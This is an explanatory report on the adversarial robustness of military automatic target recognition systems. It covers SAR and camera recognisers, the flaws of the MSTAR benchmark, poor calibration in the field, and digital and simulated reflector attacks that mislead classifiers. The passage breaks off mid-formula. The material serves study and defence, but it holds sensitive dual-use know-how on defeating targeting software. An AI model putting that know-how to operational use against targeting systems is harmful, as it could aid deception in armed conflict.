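# Adversarial robustness of target recognition systems under contested conditions

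## How a learned target recogniser works and how an opponent can mislead it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to a class, such as tank, truck or ship. The data come from cameras, infrared sensors and radars on aircraft, drones and satellites. Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed the classic design for radar images in 1993. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from physical models of radar echoes, through features experts designed by hand, to neural networks, which have dominated since the 2010s. A neural network learns from labelled example images which patterns go with which class.

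Learned recognisers work well when the images they process in use resemble their training images. In war, the target's owner has a strong incentive to make those images differ. Adversarial robustness is a recogniser's ability to keep giving correct answers when an opponent deliberately alters its input. Relevant knowledge comes from machine-learning research on deliberately altered images, most of it since 2013, and from the much older military practice of camouflage, decoys and jamming.

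### From sensor to report

The 1993 design has three stages. Prescreening quickly scans a large scene and discards ground that plainly holds no target. Discrimination examines the remaining regions more closely and separates likely targets from clutter, meaning natural features that resemble them. Classification then identifies each target. Researchers now usually call the first two stages detection. Furukawa (2018), in *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, pointed out that most neural networks for radar ATR performed only the last stage, on small images already cropped around a vehicle. A classifier tested this way never has to find the target, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how a complete system would perform.

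For each candidate object, the network computes a confidence score for each class, typically between 0 and 1. The formula that produces the score is tuned on labelled examples during training, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the answer is right nine times in ten. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system reports only objects that score above it. A lower threshold lets the system detect more of the real targets but also causes more false alarms. Radar engineers have long used the constant false alarm rate detector, which adjusts the threshold to the background around each spot to keep the rate of false alarms near a chosen level.

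Either a person then checks the recogniser's report or the system passes it on automatically. The best-documented case is NGA Maven, the image-analysis software of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video for military users. Such software is attractive because it is fast. In May 2025 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). In June, Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that the agency was putting a standard label on intelligence products that no person had touched.

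Human review protects better against false reports than against missed targets. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, uses a scenario in which people can look at only a small share of the incoming data. Software searches all of it, and people confirm what the software finds. A reviewer can therefore reject a false report but never sees a target that the software missed.

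### Camera images and radar images

An electro-optical sensor is a camera that works in visible or near-visible light. It is passive, recording light that arrives from the scene, so it needs daylight and a clear view. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is active. It sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works day and night and through cloud.

A radar's resolution depends on the length of its antenna relative to its wavelength. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite radar with a 5-centimetre wavelength would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. SAR instead takes many readings with a short antenna along the flight path and combines them to form a very long "synthetic" antenna.

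The resulting picture looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but brightness in it stands for returned radio energy and has nothing to do with colour. Metal vehicles and buildings usually shine, because they have smooth surfaces and right angles that send the pulse back. Three effects have no close counterpart in photography:

- Speckle, a salt-and-pepper grain, appears because many small reflectors share each resolution cell and the radar cannot separate them.
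- Layover shifts the tops of tall objects towards the radar, so that they can fall on top of their surroundings.
- Shadow leaves a dark area wherever the pulse could not reach.

Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest radar echoes, so two images of one tank may differ more than images of two different vehicles. X-band radar, with a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, is a usual choice for sharp images of vehicles, but according to NASA's guide it penetrates little further than the top leaves of a broadleaf forest.

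People need long training to read SAR images, which is why Zhang and colleagues call interpreting them "highly tempting" as a job for AI. The peculiarities that make these images hard for people to read also make the job hard to automate well. Measured radar images cost far more to collect and label than photographs, and developers often start with a network trained on photographs, but the features it has learned fit radar echoes imperfectly.

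### Misses, false alarms and the scores built on them

A miss is a real target that the system does not report, and a false alarm is a report where there is no target. Suppose a scene holds 100 tanks and the system issues 90 reports, of which 72 are correct. It has missed 28 tanks and raised 18 false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 72 out of 90, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reported, here 72 out of 100, or 72 percent.

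Researchers also quote a false alarm rate, the share of all non-targets that the software wrongly reports. This figure can make a system look much better than it is, because targets occupy a tiny fraction of a wide-area image. If 20 of a million candidate regions contain vehicles, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the software finds all 20 vehicles, only about 2 percent of its reports will be right.

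Evaluators usually score a detector by its mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 100 percent and measures how well the detector locates objects and classifies them. A detection counts as correct only if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Evaluators lower the confidence threshold step by step, record precision at each level of recall, average the results for each class, and average over the classes. Because mAP averages over many thresholds while a system in service runs at one, two detectors with the same mAP can perform quite differently in the field.

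A high mAP is also much harder to reach than high accuracy. The RAND team's radar detector reached an mAP of 57 percent before any attack, in scenes containing vehicles from MSTAR, the standard public set of SAR images. Classifiers given cropped images of the same vehicles exceed 99 percent accuracy.

### Why small changes can fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the classic cases, the change is too slight for a person to notice. In their Chinese review, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021) find that recognisers for both optical and SAR images are vulnerable to such examples.

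Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even the simplest kind of classifier has this problem. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Say that a positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "not a tank". Let the image have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and let each weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An opponent who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.02, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which is nothing much. But all 10,000 changes push the same way, so the total falls by

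0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.

If the total was +1, it is now −1. Under the common formula for turning such totals into confidence, the score for "tank" drops from 73 percent to 27 percent, although no pixel has changed by more than a fiftieth of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the total by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. With a larger image, the opponent can shift the total further even when the limit per pixel stays the same.

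Goodfellow and colleagues then attacked real models. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error had 99 percent error on altered images that people could still read easily. A neural network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers. A strict confidence threshold in an ATR system will therefore not reliably filter out the errors an opponent causes.

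Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear account also explains deep networks, since designers build these networks to behave almost linearly so that they train easily. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A competing explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the class in the training data but mean nothing to a human eye. The arithmetic above therefore proves that many small changes are enough to fool a model, but it does not settle how a deep network fails. For radar, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ARMOR* that the noise and low contrast of SAR images may make classifiers more sensitive to small changes than they are with photographs.

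### What the opponent knows, and where the attack happens

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no access to it and designs the attack against a substitute model instead. An attack transfers when it also works on a model other than the one it was designed against. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs. Attackers often have that kind of access to commercial online services, but they are much less likely to have it to a military system unless they capture one.

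Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort everyday photographs into ten classes, with 73 percent accuracy. To test how much protection secrecy gives, they attacked it at five levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
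| Neither | 18% |

Total secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy, but the network still performed close to chance. The test involved one small network and altered image files, and the researchers warn that results will vary from case to case. Still, the result suggests that secrecy alone is a weak defence. Evaluators use white-box attacks to measure the worst case. The most demanding form is the adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat.

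The RAND experiment was a digital attack, meaning it changed image data directly. A physical attack changes the object or the scene before the sensor records it. For military ATR this difference matters more than the difference in knowledge. An opponent who can alter pixels inside a military network already has access to it and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, could do worse things there. A physical attack needs no such access, but it has to work despite changes of distance, angle and light that the attacker does not control. The opponent must change how an object looks to mislead a camera, but must change the radio energy that reaches the receiver to mislead SAR, so a pattern that misleads a camera may have no effect on SAR.

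Real opponents may not use optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Hiding, faking and ordinary failure

An opponent can try to hide a real target, causing a miss, or create a false one, causing a false alarm. A decoy is an object meant to be taken for a real target, so it is used to cause false alarms. An opponent who makes the recogniser label a missile launcher as a lorry causes both errors, because the output omits the launcher and lists a lorry that does not exist.

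An opponent can hide real vehicles by faking others. False alarms use up reviewers' time, and Zhang and colleagues note that a flood of them can go on until users have to ignore the system. If users raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, they will miss more real targets. The RAND study's main finding is reassuring, but it does not cover this tactic. The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies, because they are hard to carry out and cheaper conventional methods often work better. It left deception with decoys for later work.

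Recognisers also fail without an attack. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. When the RAND team filmed a Jeep from a drone, one of its three models often labelled the Jeep a building, with no adversarial pattern in view. None of the models had a Jeep class, and two were not designed for desert. Radar models degrade similarly when the viewing angle or the vehicle's configuration differs from those in the training images.

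An opponent can also cause a shift, with a net, a coat of paint or some welded-on metal, and it may be impossible to tell from the image alone whether anyone intended it. The difference matters for testing, though. Testers can sample natural shift by collecting images from more places and seasons and measuring the average error, whereas an opponent looks for the one change that does the most damage and then repeats it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise to make them more robust, but the networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial examples, about the same as without that training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

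### Adversarial training

That last method, adversarial training, means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them, and it remains one of the main defences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

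Here *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, drawn from the data *D*. The model's adjustable numbers are *θ*, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker alters the image by *δ*, chosen from the set *S* of allowed alterations, for example any change of at most 0.02 per pixel.

The inner step of the formula finds, for each image, the permitted alteration that most increases the model's error. The outer step adjusts the model to make its average error on these worst cases as small as possible. Ordinary training has only the outer step, applied to unaltered images. In practice, a computer alternates between the two steps, attacking the current model and then updating it on the attacked images.

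Adversarial training gave real but partial protection. In 2017 the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on a standard set of small colour photographs correctly classified 46 percent of images under their strongest attacks. NIST describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. Wickramasinghe and colleagues report that adversarially trained models often have to be wider or deeper, which is awkward on a small satellite or a drone with little computing power.

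The formula has two further limits. The inner step is meant to find the worst alteration, but the computer finds only the worst one its search turns up, and a better search may find a worse one. Ruling that out takes certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the answer. The second limit is *S*. A model trained against tiny changes to every pixel is unprepared for a large change in one place, or for a net over the whole vehicle. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review published with a testing tool, finds that both problems persist, with claims of robustness still failing under stronger attacks and evaluators still relying on a single measure of an alteration's size, although real adversaries combine several kinds of alteration.

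## The MSTAR radar benchmark and accuracy in the field

Most of the published evidence that neural networks can recognise military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images comes from one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, collected the data in the 1990s, and the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA released part of it to the public. More than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a larger Chinese successor. Recent networks score about 99 percent on MSTAR's standard test. The few public accuracy figures for US military recognisers are far lower, partly because the standard test holds constant conditions that vary in the field.

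### The standard test

For MSTAR, an aircraft carried an X-band radar around parked vehicles and recorded them from every side at a resolution of 0.3 metres. Nine of the ten classes are Soviet designs: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and the ZIL-131 lorry. The tenth is an American bulldozer, the D7. Liu and colleagues count 14,557 images, each a small crop around one vehicle.

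The standard operating condition specifies a training set and a test set, which differ in depression angle, the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal. The network trains on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The compass directions are almost identical in both sets, as *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out, so most test images closely resemble a training image.

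Extended operating conditions deliberately vary factors such as the depression angle (30 or 45 degrees), the version of the vehicle, the resolution, the amount of noise or the part of the vehicle in view. Researchers have devised more than 50 set-ups of both kinds. They make some of the changes by editing the images, for instance blanking out a region to imitate an obstacle, but Liu and colleagues show that real obstruction by trees and buildings looks quite different.

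Recognizing vehicles in MSTAR is easier than recognizing them on a battlefield. The vehicle always sits in the centre of the crop. The standard test does not use the release's 100 larger images of empty ground, which *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) uses to vary the surroundings of vehicles. The vehicles stood on flat grassland at three sites, and most of the public images come from one of them. The test images are also public. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, warns that researchers can tune their methods to these images and so overstate how well the methods work. It recommends a new test set with secret labels.

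### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

The most serious flaw is that a classifier can identify a vehicle's class from the ground around it. Schumacher and co-workers showed this in 2004 and 2005, before neural networks dominated the field, and researchers have confirmed it many times since. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measures the effect most thoroughly. Shaya trained a modern image network on three versions of the MSTAR images: the whole image of 128 by 128 pixels; the image with its central 96 by 96 pixels blanked out, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of grass 16 pixels wide; and only a central square containing the vehicle. Shaya trained and tested each network on the same version and averaged the results of three runs.

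Shaya then repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues' dataset. It contains drone-borne radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, from small cars to lorries, in five kinds of scene at a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres. In its standard test, the training and test images both cover all five scenes. A harder test uses two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training and a city, a factory and woodland for testing.

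| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only the square around the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a network that received none of the vehicle's pixels still identified the vehicle correctly almost three times out of four, so the grass contains enough information to separate most of the classes. This doesn't show how much a network uses the grass when it has the vehicle as well, since the square around the vehicle is also enough for 98.5 percent accuracy. Shaya reports a relevant earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images and blanked out the ground only at test time. Accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, nearly as far as when they blanked out the vehicle (27 percent).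 Some of that fall probably comes from the blanking itself, because the network had not been trained on vehicles against a black background.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on each region's contribution. They divided every MSTAR image into vehicle (V), radar shadow (S) and ground clutter (C), and used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result fairly among players. Let *v* be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions keep their real pixels and noise replaces the rest. The contribution of the clutter is then

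$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(V,C)-v(V)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(S,C)-v(S)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(V,S,C)-v(V,S)\big].$$

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to any regions already present, and the weights average that gain over all six orders in which the three regions can be added. Across eight networks, the clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of the total. Someone choosing a recogniser by its MSTAR score would have picked the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, which depended most on the clutter (50 percent) and least on the vehicle (27 percent).

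Networks can identify a tank from the grass around it because the grass's radar echo depends on the plants' height, density and moisture, which differed between classes in the same way in the training and test images. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness follows almost the same pattern across the ten classes in both sets. When they randomly rescaled the ground's brightness to remove this clue, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still picked up its texture. It is unknown why each class has its own kind of ground, because the details of the data collection are not public.

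### What a change of scene costs

The ATRNet-STAR dataset was meant to overcome MSTAR's limitations. *ATRNet-STAR* reports 194,324 images, ten times as many as any earlier vehicle dataset, but Shaya notes that this total counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems. With 97,375 distinct images, the dataset is about seven times as large as MSTAR. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which proposes a new recogniser, treats MSTAR as insufficient for judging current methods and uses ATRNet-STAR.

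Of the ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tried, the best reached 96.4 percent on the standard test. This figure is probably too high, because the standard test divides the images at random. Shaya warns that a random division puts near-duplicates, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions, in both the training and test sets. In the new scenes, the ten classifiers scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent, and the one that had reached 96.4 percent scored 19.5. Six detectors, which also have to locate the vehicle, reached an mAP of 20.4 to 37.2 percent there, and the one that had been best on the standard test, with 95.5 percent, came last.

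In Shaya's tests, the network scored 96.8 percent on fresh images from the scenes it had trained in and 22.8 percent in new scenes. Cropping out the distant ground raised the second score to 30.8 percent, so the background does mislead the network in a new place, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The cropped images are 80 pixels square, and a typical vehicle in the set fills a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of each image is still shadow and nearby ground. Trees and buildings also hide parts of a vehicle from the radar or add their own echoes to the vehicle's. Training the network better to ignore background clues would therefore solve only part of the problem.

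Training on more radar images does not stop a network from relying on the background either. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that its developers first trained on about 180,000 SAR images of many kinds so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. On whole MSTAR images it scored 99.1 percent, the same as Shaya's other network, which had first been trained on photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent and the other network scored 73.3 percent. SARATR-X had therefore learned more about the background, even though the two networks had the same benchmark score.

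ATRNet-STAR also has limits as evidence about war. Its vehicles are civilian, and telling 40 types of car, van and lorry apart may be harder than telling a tank from a howitzer. On the other hand, nobody tried to hide the vehicles, which may have made them easier to recognise than targets in war.

### Angle, variant and resolution

The two-degree gap between training and test depression angles in MSTAR's standard test is tiny compared with the range of angles from which an aircraft may have to view a target. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per class. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Networks had the most difficulty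 with steep views, and those trained without images from 60 degrees reached at most 41.6 percent there.

More training images from the wrong angle do not seem to help much. Liu and colleagues trained a similar network on all their images from 15 degrees, about three times as many as Shaya used, and it scored 21.3 percent at 60 degrees, compared with 22.4 percent for Shaya's. The direction from which the radar views the vehicle matters as much. When Liu and colleagues trained on views from a 60-degree arc around each vehicle and tested on the remaining directions, the best network was right 29 percent of the time. Changing the radar reduced accuracy less. The best network still scored 89 percent on a band that was absent from the training images and 85 percent on an absent polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves).

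The evidence on vehicle variants is more limited. MSTAR includes tests in which the network must recognize a different version of a vehicle it was trained on, and many methods now achieve near-maximum scores on them. However, most of the public images come from one location, so these tests vary the vehicle but keep its surroundings largely the same. Armies also modify vehicles continually, and a dataset from the 1990s can hardly represent the changes made since.

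There is even less evidence on how resolution affects accuracy. Researchers have artificially degraded MSTAR images, but Liu and colleagues left the effect of different radars' resolutions untested because of cost. Resolution matters because armies get much of their radar imagery from satellites. The large public satellite datasets have resolutions coarser than a metre, at which small objects such as vehicles are hard to classify.

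### Simulated training images

An army rarely has radar images of its opponent's vehicles from every side. Developers can instead simulate them with software that calculates radar echoes from a three-dimensional model of each vehicle. The standard public test of this approach is SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), which pairs 1,345 measured images of ten military vehicles, five of them also in MSTAR, with simulated counterparts. The drop in accuracy when a network trains on the simulated images and classifies the measured ones shows the effect of the differences between them.

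This shift is smaller in SAMPLE than it would be in the field. SAMPLE's creators knew the measured vehicles in detail and adjusted the simulated models to match them. They also moved each measured vehicle within its image to line up with the simulated one, which *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* points out is impossible without a matching pair of images from the same angle. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, and no class has variants. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) also warn that real vehicles may differ considerably from the simulated models. A high score on SAMPLE therefore shows how well simulation can work when the real vehicle is available to copy. Even then, Liu and colleagues note that the simulated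 images differ from measured ones in ground clutter, vehicle echoes and speckle.

### Accuracy in military use

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. It had performed well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile from a side view. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data.

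This is one officer's summary in a public talk, and it doesn't include the type of sensor or the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the summary doesn't show which change caused the failure. The size of the failure is still believable, since the accuracy of Shaya's networks fell about as far from a change of angle alone, with no opponent involved.

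The other widely quoted figures concern Maven, the Pentagon project that the NGA's image-recognition software grew out of. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of the report, Maven's figure dropped to 30 percent in snow. In 2026 Air Force Times cited the same report as putting Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent for objects in general and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

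"Correctly identify" could refer to recall or to precision. If the figures are recall, the software missed 40 of every 100 real tanks, and 70 in snow. If they are precision, the number it missed is unknown. Without the soldiers' score in snow, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the software and how much from images that nobody could read.

Newer figures are scarce. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the software's early detections in drone video from Somalia were wrong. NGA lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed human" performance among the program's achievements, but gives no figures. In Ukraine, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, estimates that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He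 told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried, that he thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His estimate is a manufacturer's impression, though it runs against his company's commercial interest in selling such drones.

In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, takes the opposite view, that the technology is mature and institutions have been slow to adopt it. This view has some merit, because a recogniser that is often wrong can still be useful if it searches images that no person would have time to open. Kraus recounts a raid in which Maven's software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, and by 2022 a US Army corps was using Maven to pass as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day. Pierson's case is strongest for this kind of work, such as flagging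 change over wide areas. For targeting, Pierson concedes that it may be necessary to tell a T-72 from a T-90, that opponents modify their equipment and use deception, and that models trained on fixed data quickly go out of date.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

The worse of Simpson's two figures is arguably the 90 percent. A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the detections it reports at 90 percent are correct. Suppose that a system reports 100 detections at 90 percent and that 25 of them are right. A calibrated system would have made about 10 errors, and this one has made 75. Evaluators commonly measure the mismatch by the expected calibration error:

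$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

All *N* detections are sorted into groups *b* of similar confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and average confidence across the groups, weighted by the number of detections *n* in each. The example has only one group, so the error is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. A perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

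An analyst who checks 20 of these detections expects two mistakes but finds about 15. Raising the reporting threshold from 50 to 85 percent removes none of the errors, because they have the same score as the correct detections. An analyst who trusts the score may not check at all. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Pierson writes that US intelligence has little doctrine for handling confidence scores in operations.

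Confidence scores can become inaccurate in the field, even if the software distinguishes targets from other objects as well as it did in the laboratory, because real targets may be rarer there. If half of the objects in the calibration images were real targets and a score of 90 percent was accurate for them, the evidence behind that score favours "target" by nine to one. If only one candidate in 28 is a real target in the field, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 27. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 27, or 1 to 3, so a detection scored at 90 percent is right one time in four.

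Developers can correct the scores by rescaling them to match the accuracy they observe, but this requires labelled images from the new conditions, which are hard to get during a war. Rescaling would also only change every score of 90 in the example to 25. Users would know how bad the detections were, but not which 25 were real.

A further experiment by Shaya suggests one way such errors arise. Three quarters of the 40 vehicle classes had training images from the test angle, and the other quarter had images only from a different angle, as in a military reference library with gaps. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognised vehicles from the second group 9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no class had images from the test angle. They assigned almost 90 percent of the second group's images to classes in the first group, apparently because they had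 learned to associate the test angle with those classes. Shaya calls these misidentifications confident, but the study does not report confidence scores, and the networks had no way to answer "unknown".

Shaya's remedy can be applied without a better network. A radar system records the angle of each image, so it can compare that angle with the nearest one in its library for every candidate class and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This check covers only conditions that the system records about itself, and the viewing angle is one of the few. An image's metadata does not show whether the vehicle has new paint or whether its owner has placed reflectors around it.

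## Perturbed radar images, from altered pixels to reflecting objects

Radar recognisers can fail without an opponent when the terrain or viewing angle differs from their training data. Since about 2020, researchers have also made them fail on purpose, first by altering image files and later by simulating objects that reflect radar energy. Both kinds of attack can make MSTAR classifiers wrong most of the time. However, nobody has published a test in which a real radar recorded a real vehicle carrying such objects, so it is unclear how well these attacks would work in the field.

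### Attacks on image files

Researchers usually report a fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that a classifier gets wrong after an attack. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021) reports how nine networks performed on MSTAR under the standard white-box attack, which searches step by step for the worst change within a small limit per pixel. Accuracy dropped by more than 90 percent. On satellite images of ships, the accuracy of all nine networks ended below 30 percent. The networks also assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

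These results depend on how the testers limit the attack. When the limit applied to the combined size of all the changes instead of to each pixel, most of the MSTAR networks kept high accuracy, but two lightweight networks, suited to devices with little computing power, did not. Accuracy on unaltered images was a poor guide to robustness. For example, AConvNet, a compact network designed for radar images, classified unaltered images well but was vulnerable to most attacks.

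The standard attack computes a separate change for each image and requires full knowledge of the network. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a single pattern that was made without access to the target network's parameters, design or training data and added to every image. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels and fooled eight networks 64.6 percent of the time on average.

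Part of that effect comes from networks that fail under almost any disturbance. In one comparison, a universal pattern fooled the network ShuffleNet on 77 percent of images, but random noise of the same strength fooled it on 73 percent. ResNet50 withstood the noise, which fooled it on only 3 percent of images, but the designed pattern fooled it on 67 percent.

Error rates also varied by vehicle. In the same comparison, each of the eight networks misidentified at least 78 of 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer, but seven of them misidentified at most 24 of 100 images of the T-72 tank. Wrong answers clustered on two labels, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the T-72, and an opponent trying to hide a lorry gains little if the software reports a tank instead.

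Very small pixel changes are less threatening than white-box results suggest. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared nine pixel attacks on eight networks. When the standard attack was limited to changing each pixel by about half a percent of the brightness range, it fooled the networks it was designed against 54 percent of the time on average, but other networks only about 1 percent of the time.

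Median filtering, an ordinary image-processing step that replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, undid most of these attacks. After Peng and colleagues filtered the attacked images, only one of the nine attacks still fooled the networks more than 12 percent of the time. The stronger universal patterns mostly survived this kind of filtering. The nine attacks weren't designed to withstand the filter, so the test doesn't show that filtering would stop an adaptive attack.

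*SRAW-Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty of subtle attacks on radar images to the sparse information in those images, which means an effective attack needs stronger and more visible changes. The paper also describes how robustness scores can mislead. A network that recognises a vehicle largely by the ground around it, as many MSTAR networks do, may give the same answer when an opponent alters the vehicle. A high score can therefore come from the same reliance on background that makes the network fail in a new place.

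All these attacks are digital and need access to the recorded image, so the results are more useful for understanding the classifiers than for judging the danger to them.

### Changes that a reflecting object could cause

A pixel attack can brighten or darken any part of a radar image, but an object placed on or near a vehicle cannot. The object reflects radio energy back to the radar and appears in the image as a bright spot. The spot's shape depends partly on the radar, and its brightness depends on the viewing angle. A successful attack limited to such changes is better evidence of what would happen in the field, because it doesn't rely on patterns that no object could produce.

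Peng and colleagues imposed this limit with an established formula for the radar echoes of simple shapes. For each image they computed one, two or three reflecting points and added the resulting bright spots to the image file. They tested the attack on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly. On average, one point fooled the networks 53.7 percent of the time, two points 77.1 percent and three points 87.2 percent. In one example, AConvNet misclassified a 2S1 as a tank with 97 percent confidence. The attack also withstood image processing better than most pixel attacks. Resizing the images made no difference to the three-point attack, and the median filter reduced its fooling rate only to 62.7 percent.

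This limit was still too loose. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that the method allowed reflecting points in the vehicle's radar shadow, where an object would return no echo. Peng and colleagues also computed a new arrangement for each image. A real opponent could do the same only by knowing where the radar would be and rearranging the objects before each pass.

Lemeire and colleagues, who work mainly at Adelaide University, dropped the assumption that the opponent knows the viewing angle. They calculated the echoes of a few simulated reflectors from the physics of radar and looked for one fixed arrangement that would mislead AConvNet from all the angles in MSTAR. Their simulation treats the image of a vehicle with reflectors as a sum of two images:

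$$O(s + r,\, a) \approx O(s,\, a) + O(r,\, a)$$

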